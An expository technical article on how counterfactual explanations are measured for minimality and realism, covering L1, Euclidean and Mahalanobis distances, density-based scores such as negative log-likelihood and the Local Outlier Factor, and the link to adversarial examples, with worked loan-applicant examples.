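# Measuring whether a counterfactual explanation is realistic and minimal: L1 distance, density-based realism scores and AUROC

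## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what makes one minimal or realistic

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, explains a machine-learning model's decision about an input by showing a changed version of that input that the model classifies differently. Counterfactuals are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to the people who build them or are affected by them. Many algorithms produce counterfactuals, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) already reviewed 39 papers. Researchers compare these methods mainly by how little their counterfactuals change the input and how closely they resemble real data. They measure the size of the change with a distance, commonly the Euclidean (straight-line) distance or the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes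 over all features. They measure resemblance with density, which is how concentrated real data is around a point according to a statistical model, or with the AUROC, which measures how reliably a score's ranking separates counterfactuals from real examples.

### The search for the nearest different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave counterfactual explanations their standard form in machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their opening example is a refused loan. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Her application as filed is the original input, approval is the target class, and the same application with the higher income is the counterfactual. The explanation deliberately leaves out the model's internals. Even the small neural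 network in one of their tests had 941 weights, and listing them would not help anyone. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and give her an idea of what to change next time.

An income of £90,000 would presumably have secured the loan too, but it makes a poor explanation. The requirement that a counterfactual stay close to the actual case comes from the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows what goes wrong without this requirement. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan receives a counterfactual that makes the change she needs but also changes her gender to male, although the model ignores gender. The combined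 change would get the loan approved, but it wrongly suggests that her gender counted against her.

So Wachter and colleagues pose a search problem: reach the target class at the least distance from the original input. In symbols,

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

where x is the original input, x′ the candidate, f(x′) the model's score for the candidate, y′ the score that the counterfactual should reach, and d a distance. (They recommend an L1 distance that weights each feature by how much it varies in the data.) The weight λ sets how much a missed target costs relative to distance. In practice the algorithm solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

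A toy case shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the score equals income in thousands of pounds, the target is 45, and d is the absolute change in income from 30. At λ = 0.05 the sum is smallest at an income of 35, well short of approval, because raising income further adds more to d than it takes off the penalty for missing the target. At λ = 0.5 the minimum moves to 44, and at λ = 5 to 44.9. A real model's score is not a straight line, and the search can stall in a local minimum, so the authors start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations.

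The formula doesn't require x′ to be something that could exist. The paper reports this problem on a dataset of law students. Its model predicted first-year grades from three features: earlier grade average, entrance exam score, and race, which the data records as 0 or 1. The goal was to find what would have to change for each student's prediction to equal the average. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a race value of 0, the search under plain squared Euclidean distance returned a race value of −1. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far above the top of the scale. Rescaling the features brought the grade average back to 2.9. People had to notice both faults and fix them by hand, because both results were valid solutions under the formula.

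### The same formula describes an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, with no meaningful change to a human eye. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), looked for the smallest change r to an image x that gives it a chosen label l:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

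The last condition keeps each of the m pixel values in its permitted range. If x′ = x + r and l is the target class, this is the counterfactual search with Euclidean distance. Szegedy and colleagues also replace the hard constraint with a penalty and adjust its weight. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far the likeness goes when the model is locally linear, with score f(x) = w·x + b. If Wachter's search lands exactly on a target score s, the change it makes is

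$$\frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, changes the input by −f(x)w/‖w‖². The counterfactual change is identical when s = 0, the score at the decision boundary. It also matches Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack, given a suitable constant. The proof covers only the linear approximation, but a gradient-based search relies on that approximation at every step.

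Counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks share the same mathematics, but Wachter and colleagues distinguished them in two ways. Attacks tend to make tiny changes to many features, whereas an explanation should change only a few, and the images that attacks produce seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. From the second difference, they concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original. The demand for realism comes from this argument, which is still the usual one for it. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) repeat it almost unchanged in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. They argue that an adversarial image often gets the target class and stays close to the original, and fails only on plausibility, which is many papers' name for realism.

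Not everyone accepts that realism separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the features mean to people. For example, an applicant can make sense of a change in income, but not of a change in pixel 4,017. Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that is never wrong. The nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 will be a real 9 that looks rather like the 3. This image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which describes a method for training models on their own counterfactuals, treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example when the change is small enough, whatever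 the true label.

Freiesleben's criterion seems the best of these as a definition, but it is awkward as a metric because someone has to supply the true label of a synthetic point, and some points have no true label. Measuring realism requires only data, and it also detects the most common failure. As Freiesleben explains, the training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike any training image, so the model's label for it means little. This is less of a problem for tables with a few meaningful columns.

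A counterfactual can be close and realistic but still misclassified, so requiring realism does not rule out all adversarial examples. Some attacks aim for realistic inputs because people are less likely to notice them. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare one such attack with an explanation method that also uses a generative model to confine its search to realistic inputs. The two again solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and no features must stay fixed.

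### Five properties that papers tend to run together

A counterfactual is valid if the model being explained assigns it the target class. Each counterfactual is either valid or not, and papers usually report the share that are valid.

Minimality is how close the change is to the smallest one that would alter the decision. In a loan example from Verma and colleagues, an applicant named Alice could get her mortgage with $10,000 more income. A counterfactual that gave her $50,000 more income would also be valid, but it would be far from minimal.

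Sparsity is how few features change. It can conflict with minimality, since one large change may be easier to understand than five small ones with a smaller total.

Realism is how much the counterfactual resembles real data, and it concerns combinations of features as well as single values. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) use the example of a house that a model predicts will not sell for $300,000. A counterfactual house with one bedroom and six bathrooms would be unrealistic, even though one bedroom is ordinary and six bathrooms are possible. Realism also depends on the reference set, which is the set of real examples the counterfactual is compared with. Schut and colleagues argue that this set should contain only the target class, because a tiny house in a cheap area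 may be realistic as a house but not as an expensive one.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person concerned could make the change it describes. Changing a house's location from Boston to New York would be realistic but not actionable, because the owner cannot move the house there.

Schut and colleagues add that a counterfactual should be unambiguous. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may fall just across the model's decision boundary without helping a person understand what makes a digit a 4. This requirement conflicts with minimality, because the smallest change that alters the model's prediction ends right at the boundary.

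The literature does not use these words consistently. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, call the L1 distance "proximity" and count changed features for "sparsity". *ACE* (2025), which presents an explanation method designed to minimize queries to the model, reports the L1 distance as its measure of sparsity. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), on fairness between individuals and groups, "minimality" means the number of features changed. Papers also measure "plausibility" differently, so two papers that both report a gain in it may have measured different things. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a neural network's error in reconstructing the counterfactual, while the benchmark *CEL* (2026) uses the counterfactual's likelihood under a density model.

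The most thorough inventory is *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of automatic metrics for explanations of every type. It covers 362 publications that propose a metric or a variant, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. The "minimality" group, which includes both distance and the number of changed features, draws on 25 publications. Another 11 propose ways to measure closeness to real data, from density estimates to distances from the nearest training examples, and 7 deal with actionability. These counts show how often researchers proposed a metric, not how often they use it. An earlier review listed in the paper found 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone.

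Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a threshold for a good score, and that there is no consensus on which metric to use when. They also point out a circularity that particularly affects counterfactuals. Many explanation methods search for a point that is close and plausible according to some formula. If researchers then evaluate the result with the same formula, a good score mainly shows that the search worked.

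### An example with two features

An example small enough to compute by hand helps show which counterfactuals score well on each metric. Loan applicants have two features, income (feature 1) and savings (feature 2), both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The real data follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, so applicants with low incomes mostly have low savings too. The reference set is the whole population. The model approves an application when feature 1 is at least 0 and ignores feature 2.

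The original input is an applicant at (−1, −1), one standard deviation below average on both features. The model rejects her. Her combination of values is not unusual, because when one feature is low, the other usually is too. Three candidate counterfactuals all raise feature 1 to 0 and differ only in their value for feature 2.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Change from the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
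| Original input | −1 | −1 | none |
| A | 0 | −1 | feature 1 only |
| C | 0 | −0.71 | feature 1, and feature 2 by a little |
| B | 0 | 0 | both features by the same amount |

All three points are valid and equally ambiguous, because they lie exactly on the decision boundary. Point A is the nearest approved point. With w = (1, 0), a current score of −1 and a target score of 0, the formula of Pawelczyk and colleagues gives a change of (1, 0), which leads to A. Wachter's search and the DeepFool attack would also arrive at A. Its weakness is that people with average incomes seldom have savings that low. Point B is the average applicant, in the most crowded part of the data. Point C lies between A and B, and its second coordinate puts it about midway when real applicants are ranked by typicality.

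Verma and colleagues draw a similar situation, with a short path across the boundary that leaves the data and a longer one that stays within it, and they favour the longer one. That is sensible for Alice, who wants advice. But under B, the applicant would raise her savings, which the model doesn't use, so B repeats the mistake in Freiesleben's example about gender. B is more realistic but less faithful, where faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model has learned, as opposed to what the data looks like.

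## What L1 distance measures

The L1 distance between an original input x and a counterfactual x′, each with d features, is

$$\|x'-x\|_1=\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x'_i-x_i|$$

L1 distance is also called Manhattan distance because it is the length of a walk between two corners on a street grid. For the loan applicant at (−1, −1), point A at (0, −1) changes only feature 1, by 1, so its L1 distance is 1.00. Point C at (0, −0.71) has a distance of 1 + 0.29 = 1.29, and point B at (0, 0) has a distance of 1 + 1 = 2.00. Lower is better, so A ranks first and B, the average applicant, ranks last.

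Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It ranks the three points in the same order as L1, but their scores are closer together, at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.41. The two distances can also rank points differently. A counterfactual that raised feature 1 by 1.6 and left feature 2 alone would score 1.6 on both, making it closer than B by L1 but further away by Euclidean distance.

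### One large change or several small ones

The choice between L1 and Euclidean distance matters most when an explanation method minimises the distance. Suppose the lender adopts a model that uses both features and approves the applicant if twice the rise in feature 1 plus the rise in feature 2 is at least 2. The points at a given L1 distance from her form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As the diamond grows, it first meets the decision boundary at a corner, where feature 1 has risen by 1 and feature 2 is unchanged. The points at a given Euclidean distance form a circle, which first meets the boundary where feature 1 has risen by 0.8 and feature 2 by 0.4. This second change is shorter in Euclidean terms (0.89 against 1) but longer in L1 terms (1.2 against 1).

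The same result follows from how much each small change adds to the distance. Under squared Euclidean distance, raising a feature from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, so the search spreads the change across features. Under L1 both steps add 0.1, so the total is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that moves the model's score most per unit. L1 only tends to concentrate changes in this way. If feature 1 could rise by no more than 0.5, the search would have to change feature 2 as well, and a curved boundary may meet the diamond along a side rather than at a corner.

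Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 partly because of this tendency. In their law-school data, searching with a rescaled squared Euclidean distance changed the earlier grade average of all five students in their table, while searching with a rescaled L1 distance left all five averages unchanged. For the student with a grade average of 2.7, the L1 search changed only the entrance exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9. This result fits the geometry, although the table has only five students and the two searches also rescaled the features differently.

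However, a low L1 distance does not guarantee a sparse counterfactual. A distance of 2 can come from one feature that changes by 2 or from a hundred features that each change by 0.02. Counting the changed features (the L0 distance) distinguishes these cases but ignores the size of each change, which is why *NICE* (2021) calls sparsity a very rough measure of distance. A survey, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that most work on counterfactuals used L0, L1, Euclidean distance or L∞, which is the largest change to any single feature. Minimising L∞ spreads the change across features even more than minimising Euclidean distance does. In the example with the new model, it would raise both features by 0.67.

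### Units, scaling and categories

Adding up changes makes sense only if they are in comparable units. Suppose one counterfactual raises an applicant's income by £2,000, and another reduces her number of loans by one. With income in pounds, the L1 distances are 2,000 and 1, so the loan change looks much smaller. With income in tens of thousands of pounds, the distances are 0.2 and 1, so the income change looks smaller, although the counterfactuals are the same.

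Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from its own median:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|x'_i-x_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, and their median, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is £10,000. If half the applicants have one loan and half have two, the median is 1.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, so the MAD is 0.5. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD gives 0.2 for a £2,000 change in income and 2 for a change of one loan. The loan change is now ten times as large as the income change, whereas in raw L1 it was 2,000 times smaller.

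Standardising the features, as in the loan example, also removes the units, but the standard deviation is more sensitive to extreme values than the MAD. If the highest earner made £1 million instead of £100,000, the standard deviation of the five incomes would rise from about £29,000 to about £389,000, while the MAD would stay at £10,000. However, the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the data shares one value, and the formula then divides by zero. This happens with every yes-or-no feature that does not split the data exactly in half, so such features need another rule.

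Neither method shows that two changes are equivalent for the person concerned. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine a lender whose training data equates one more year in a job with $5,000 of annual income, and a competitor whose data equates it with $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations, and there is no standard outside the data for deciding which scale is right.

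How to encode categories is another arbitrary choice. Models usually receive them in one-hot form, with one column per category, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. If an applicant goes from renting to owning her home, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so this one change counts for 2. A change in a yes-or-no feature stored in a single column would count for 1. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) constrains the entries for each category feature to sum to 1, so no entry can change alone. Standardising these columns increases the distance further. A column that applies to 1% of applicants has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so moving into that category from one that covers half the applicants would count for about 12.

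Gower distance, a common choice for mixed data, avoids this. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts a changed category as 1, and averages over the features. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) builds its distance from the same terms, and *GeCo* (2021), a method designed for speed, uses the same definition. The weights are still a convention. For example, going from renting to owning counts as much as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

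Papers from 2025 and 2026 make these choices differently, so two figures both called L1 may not be comparable. *FlowCF* (2026) standardises the numerical features, divides their L1 distance by the number of such features, and reports categorical changes separately. On that scale A would score 0.50 and B 1.00. *FCx* (2026) also separates the two feature types, but multiplies the result by −1 so that closer counterfactuals score higher. Liedeker and colleagues report the plain sum.

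Some other recent work doesn't use L1. The benchmark *CEL* reports Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed categories when the data is mixed, and *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) also uses Euclidean distance. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) keeps counterfactuals close with a weighted cosine distance, which compares only the proportions between feature values, so if all of an applicant's scaled values doubled, the distance would be zero. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives Manhattan and Gower as examples of a distance metric, and *XposedMIA* (2026), which uses explanations to infer whether a model's training data included a particular record, computes nine different distances.

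L1 is therefore common but not standard, and the choice of distance affects which method ranks best. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a method that minimises a distance tailored to its data will do badly on a benchmark that uses a generic distance.

### A small change is not always a minimal one

L1 distance measures how large a change is but not how large it had to be. In the original loan example, A is minimal at 1.00, so B, at 2.00, is twice as far away as necessary. An applicant whose feature 1 is at −0.1 needs a change of only 0.1. A counterfactual at distance 0.5 from her is therefore five times as far away as necessary, even though it is closer to her than A is to the first applicant. For an applicant at −3, a distance of 3.00 is minimal.

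An average L1 distance thus depends on both how well a method searches and how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary. If two methods explain the same model's predictions on the same inputs, and both always find a valid counterfactual, the distance to the boundary is the same for both and the comparison is fair. The average still doesn't show how much either method could improve. Measuring that would require dividing each distance by the smallest valid distance for the same input, which is rarely known.

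Some methods can compute the smallest distance at which a counterfactual exists. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that when the model is linear, the search under weighted L1 is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. MACE, a method by Karimi and colleagues, also handles decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. It translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. MACE then tries a shorter distance if one exists, or a longer distance if the solver proves that none does. Each step halves the range that contains the smallest distance, and the search stops when that range is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

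They compared MACE with other methods on 500 people per dataset whom the model had classified negatively. On credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 42% closer in L1 than those from Actionable Recourse, an optimisation method for linear models. The gain was 10% on data about pretrial bail and 5% on census data, though Actionable Recourse had returned a usable answer for only 18% of the people in the census data. Against a modified version of Feature Tweaking, a method for tree-based models, the gain with random forests was 96% on the credit data and 28% on the bail data. The gain also depended on MACE's tolerance. With a decision tree on the credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were 66% closer than the nearest real example at a tolerance of 0.001 and 96% closer at 0.00001, presumably because many of the smallest valid changes were shorter than 0.001.

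Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made exact search for neural networks comparable in speed to gradient-based methods. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, used this type of search as a baseline. For a neural network trained on Californian housing data, the exact minimum distance averaged 0.02, while the distance found by Wachter's search averaged 0.08. *XposedMIA* uses the distance to a returned counterfactual to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, since the counterfactual is expected to lie close to the boundary. The fourfold gap in *CONFEX* suggests that this estimate can be poor.

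On German credit data, Bilkhoo and colleagues report an average L1 distance of 0.40 for Wachter's search and 1.69 for an exact search, which should find the smallest possible distance. They explain that only 84% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search were valid, and an invalid one can be arbitrarily close to the original input. That share of failures seems too small to account for the whole gap. The exact search also had to keep every category properly coded, and a search without that rule could reduce the distance by changing a category only partway. Distances are worth comparing only among valid, well-formed counterfactuals. *FlowCF* excludes the invalid ones from its averages for this metric.

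An easier option is to divide the distance by something other than the minimum. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) uses a baseline distance for each dataset, because raw distances vary with the feature space. Its counterfactuals, built by reusing earlier cases, averaged about 1.2 times the baseline distance, and 1.55 times on the dataset where they did worst. *FOCUS* (2019) divides by the distance that a competing method achieved for the same input. A ratio below 1 means that the method achieved a shorter distance than the competing one, though both distances may be far above the minimum.

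### Effort, errors and features that move together

L1 distance requires no trained model, anyone can recompute it, and it allows direct comparison between methods when the data and scaling are fixed. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) also interprets it as the effort needed to make the changes. If features are independent, the paper argues, the total effort is the sum of the efforts for each feature, and it is reasonable to assume that each effort grows in proportion to the change.

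Wachter and colleagues offer another reading, which suits a person checking her file for mistakes. A typing error in her income has no effect on her savings entry, so it makes sense to treat errors as independent. If the error e in each feature follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|e|/b), then the negative log density of a set of errors is the sum of the |e|/b terms plus a constant. That sum is a weighted L1 distance, so the nearest counterfactual is the one that the most likely set of errors would explain. On this reading, the applicant at (−1, −1) should see A, because a wrong income figure alone could have led to her being refused the loan.

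L1 is less suitable for advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) points out that using distance to measure effort assumes that a person can act directly on each feature difference, and that larger actions always mean both a larger distance and more effort. Both assumptions can fail when one feature influences another. If the applicant's savings would grow automatically as her income rose, a better job might take her all the way to B. L1 would still count the changes in both income and savings, even though she only had to get the better job.

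Changing one feature can also change another. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that uses income and length of employment. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary resets her length of employment, and may be refused again despite earning the extra income. Someone who stays in her job until she gets a raise increases both features, so she needs a smaller raise than the explanation states. They add that the same change is harder for some people than for others, which no single set of weights can reflect.

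The nearest counterfactual may be impossible. With a random forest on the census data, Karimi and colleagues found that 20.4% of the nearest counterfactuals by L1 changed the person's age. When they ruled out any change of age, the distance for those people doubled on average. L1 also doesn't account for what a change means. A change of a given size adds the same distance whether or not the model uses that feature, and adversarial changes to an image can get a good L1 score.

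### Distances that allow for correlation

Mahalanobis distance takes account of which features usually move together. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) builds on DACE, an explanation method that combines this distance with a score for outliers. The formula is

$$d_M(x,x')=\sqrt{(x'-x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x'-x)}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In the loan example, a change of a in feature 1 and b in feature 2 has a squared distance of (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36. The last term in the bracket makes it cheaper to move both features in the same direction. A now scores 1.67, C 1.31 and B 1.05, the reverse of the L1 order. The nearest approved point of all is (0, −0.2), at distance 1.00. It raises savings by 0.8, exactly what a correlation of 0.8 predicts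 for someone whose income is higher by 1. Units cancel out too, because rescaling a feature also rescales Σ.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, go further. They argue that the usual search in effect draws the counterfactual from a region around the original input, with no connection to the data. They propose treating the original input and the counterfactual as two correlated draws from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the two are correlated. Given x, the expected counterfactual is then

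$$m=(1-\alpha)\mu+\alpha x$$

and the search minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance from m, plus a penalty for missing the target class. The point m lies on the line between the average of the data and the original input. With α close to 1, this is nearly the Mahalanobis distance from the original input, and with α close to 0 the original input hardly matters.

At α = 0.5, the point m for the loan applicant is (−0.5, −0.5). The four distances compare as follows.

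| Point | L1 | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Williams and colleagues, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| C | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The new distance favours B even more strongly than Mahalanobis distance does. But it also gives the unchanged original input a score of 0.53, the same as B, and gives zero only to the point halfway between them. It combines closeness to the original input with closeness to the average. That may be a sensible goal for a search, but the score is a poor measure of minimality because it doesn't show which of the two a counterfactual achieved.

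Williams and colleagues tested the idea by substituting their distance into four existing methods on four tabular datasets. Their main measure was the share of a counterfactual's five nearest real examples that have the target label. It rose in all 16 comparisons, for example from 0.18 to 0.42 for Wachter's search on a dataset about rice. Euclidean distance from the original input also rose in 15 of the 16, as expected. But the neighbour measure is a weak test of realism. In the loan example, an applicant with average savings and an income ten standard deviations above the mean would get a perfect score, because the real applicants nearest to her all have high incomes.

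They also counted needless changes, meaning features that could return to their original values without losing the target class. This number rose in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest relative increase was for Wachter's search on home-equity loan data, from 1.8 features to 6.9. Williams and colleagues attribute this increase to the data varying mainly along a direction that is of little use to the classifier, so counterfactuals had to change many features at once to stay close to the data. Point B also has one needless change.

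The proposal handles differences in units, and correlations as far as a Gaussian distribution can describe them, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix and choosing α. It doesn't account for how hard or unwelcome a change would be for a person, because the covariance matrix only describes how features vary together. The paper's own survey illustrates this limitation. Online participants saw pairs of counterfactuals from different methods and chose the more satisfying one. No method won across all three datasets, some people preferred larger changes, and many seemed to choose by how a change would affect them personally. In a scenario about predicting lung cancer, one participant explained a choice with "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day".

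## What density-based realism scores measure

L1 distance compares a counterfactual with the original input, whereas a realism score compares it with the reference set. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) defines plausibility as high likelihood under the distribution that generated the data, and adds that some people interpret this as not being an outlier. If higher likelihood is always better, then B, the average loan applicant, is the most realistic counterfactual, but A and C may be just as acceptable if a counterfactual only has to avoid being an outlier.

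### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a point is minus the natural logarithm of its estimated density, so a lower value means a denser location. In the loan example, the density is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which gives

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x)=\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For every point, the first two terms are 1.84 and −0.51, which add up to 1.33. The third is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average applicant. For A, at (0, −1), this term is half of 1/0.36, or 1.39, so A's NLL is 1.33 + 1.39 = 2.72.

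| Point | NLL | Share of real applicants with a higher NLL | Mean distance to the 10 nearest of 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.88 | 57% | about 0.10 |
| A | 2.72 | 25% | about 0.15 |
| C | 2.03 | 50% | about 0.11 |
| B | 1.33 | 0% have a lower one | about 0.08 |

NLL ranks the three counterfactuals in the opposite order to L1. It also rates the original input as more realistic than A or C, because income and savings are correlated.

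The difference of 1.39 between A and B means that real applicants are four times as dense around B. The values themselves mean little. If the lender recorded income in units a tenth of the size, every NLL would rise by 2.30, so a paper's average NLL is comparable only with others computed on the same data, in the same units and with the same density model. The share of real examples that score worse is easier to interpret. A quarter of real applicants are in sparser places than A, so A is unusual but hardly impossible. (The AUROC computed from NLL relies on the same ranking.)

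The density of real data has to be estimated, for example with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with its own centre and shape. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, included such a model in the search for counterfactuals. They replaced the mixture with convex approximations, which keep the optimisation tractable and guarantee that the counterfactual's density stays above a chosen level.

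A kernel estimate places a small bell curve on every real example and averages the curves. The researcher chooses the width of the curves, called the bandwidth, and this choice can reverse which of two points scores as more realistic. Suppose the data have one feature and two real examples, at −1 and 1. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the NLL is 0.92 at either example and 2.23 at the midpoint. With a bandwidth of 2, it is 1.83 at the examples and 1.74 at the midpoint, so the empty gap counts as more realistic than the data. A Gaussian mixture with too few components has the same problem.

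A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns an invertible function f from the data to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_Z. The density of the data then follows from

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Flows can fit complicated shapes, such as the distribution of images, but their errors are harder to spot than a badly chosen bandwidth.

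### Distance to real examples and the Local Outlier Factor

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids fitting a density model. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, measures plausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to its q nearest training examples:

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N_q(x')}\|x'-x_i\|$$

The last column of the table gives the values to expect in the loan example with 1,000 random applicants and q = 10. They are in the same order as the NLL values because neighbours are closer where data is denser.

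This score has the same problem with units as L1, since rescaling one feature can change which examples are nearest. It also depends on the size of the reference set. With two features, a hundred times as much data brings the neighbours about ten times closer, whereas with 100 features it brings them less than 5% closer. The metric catalogue published by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several variants. Some papers measure the distance to the nearest example of a particular class, and some divide by the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. That division has an odd effect: a larger change can improve the score. (Scores based on autoencoders, such as IM1 and IM2, use reconstruction errors instead of distances to neighbours.)

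An explanation method can also score well by returning training examples as its counterfactuals. FACE does this, so its counterfactuals stay within the data by construction, as *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) points out. With q = 1, such a counterfactual has a distance of zero even if it describes the most unusual person in the dataset.

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) allows for the fact that a gap may be normal in one part of the data and strange in another. It compares the density around a point with the density around that point's k nearest neighbours:

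$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)}$$

The local reachability density (lrd) of a point is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from that point to its k nearest neighbours. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour z is the ordinary distance between them or the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. A LOF near 1 means the data around x is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a much higher value means x is an outlier.

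Suppose six real applicants have savings of £0, £100, £200, £10,000, £11,000 and £12,000, and k = 2. A counterfactual with £600 has an average reachability distance of £450. Its neighbours, at £200 and £100, have averages of £150 and £200, so its LOF is the mean of 450/150 and 450/200, which is 2.63. A counterfactual with £13,000 has an average of £2,000. Its neighbours, at £12,000 and £11,000, have averages of £1,500 and £2,000, so its LOF is 1.17. Nearest-neighbour distance gives the opposite ranking, because the average distance to the two nearest applicants is £450 for the first counterfactual and £1,500 for the second.

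LOF therefore measures relative density, so the applicant with £13,000 scores close to 1 despite being in a sparse region. This limits what one can conclude from results like those of Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), who report LOF as a ratio in *ElliCE*. All the methods they compared scored close to 1, which they take as a sign of good plausibility, but this also suggests that the score hardly distinguishes between the methods.

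Other papers report LOF on different scales. The scikit-learn library reverses the sign, so the two counterfactuals above would score −2.63 and −1.17, and *ACE* treats anything below −1.5 as an outlier. Bilkhoo and colleagues use only the resulting label, +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier, and average it over the counterfactuals, so higher is better, unlike with the ratio. The label also discards information, since a LOF of 1.6 and a LOF of 16 both become −1.

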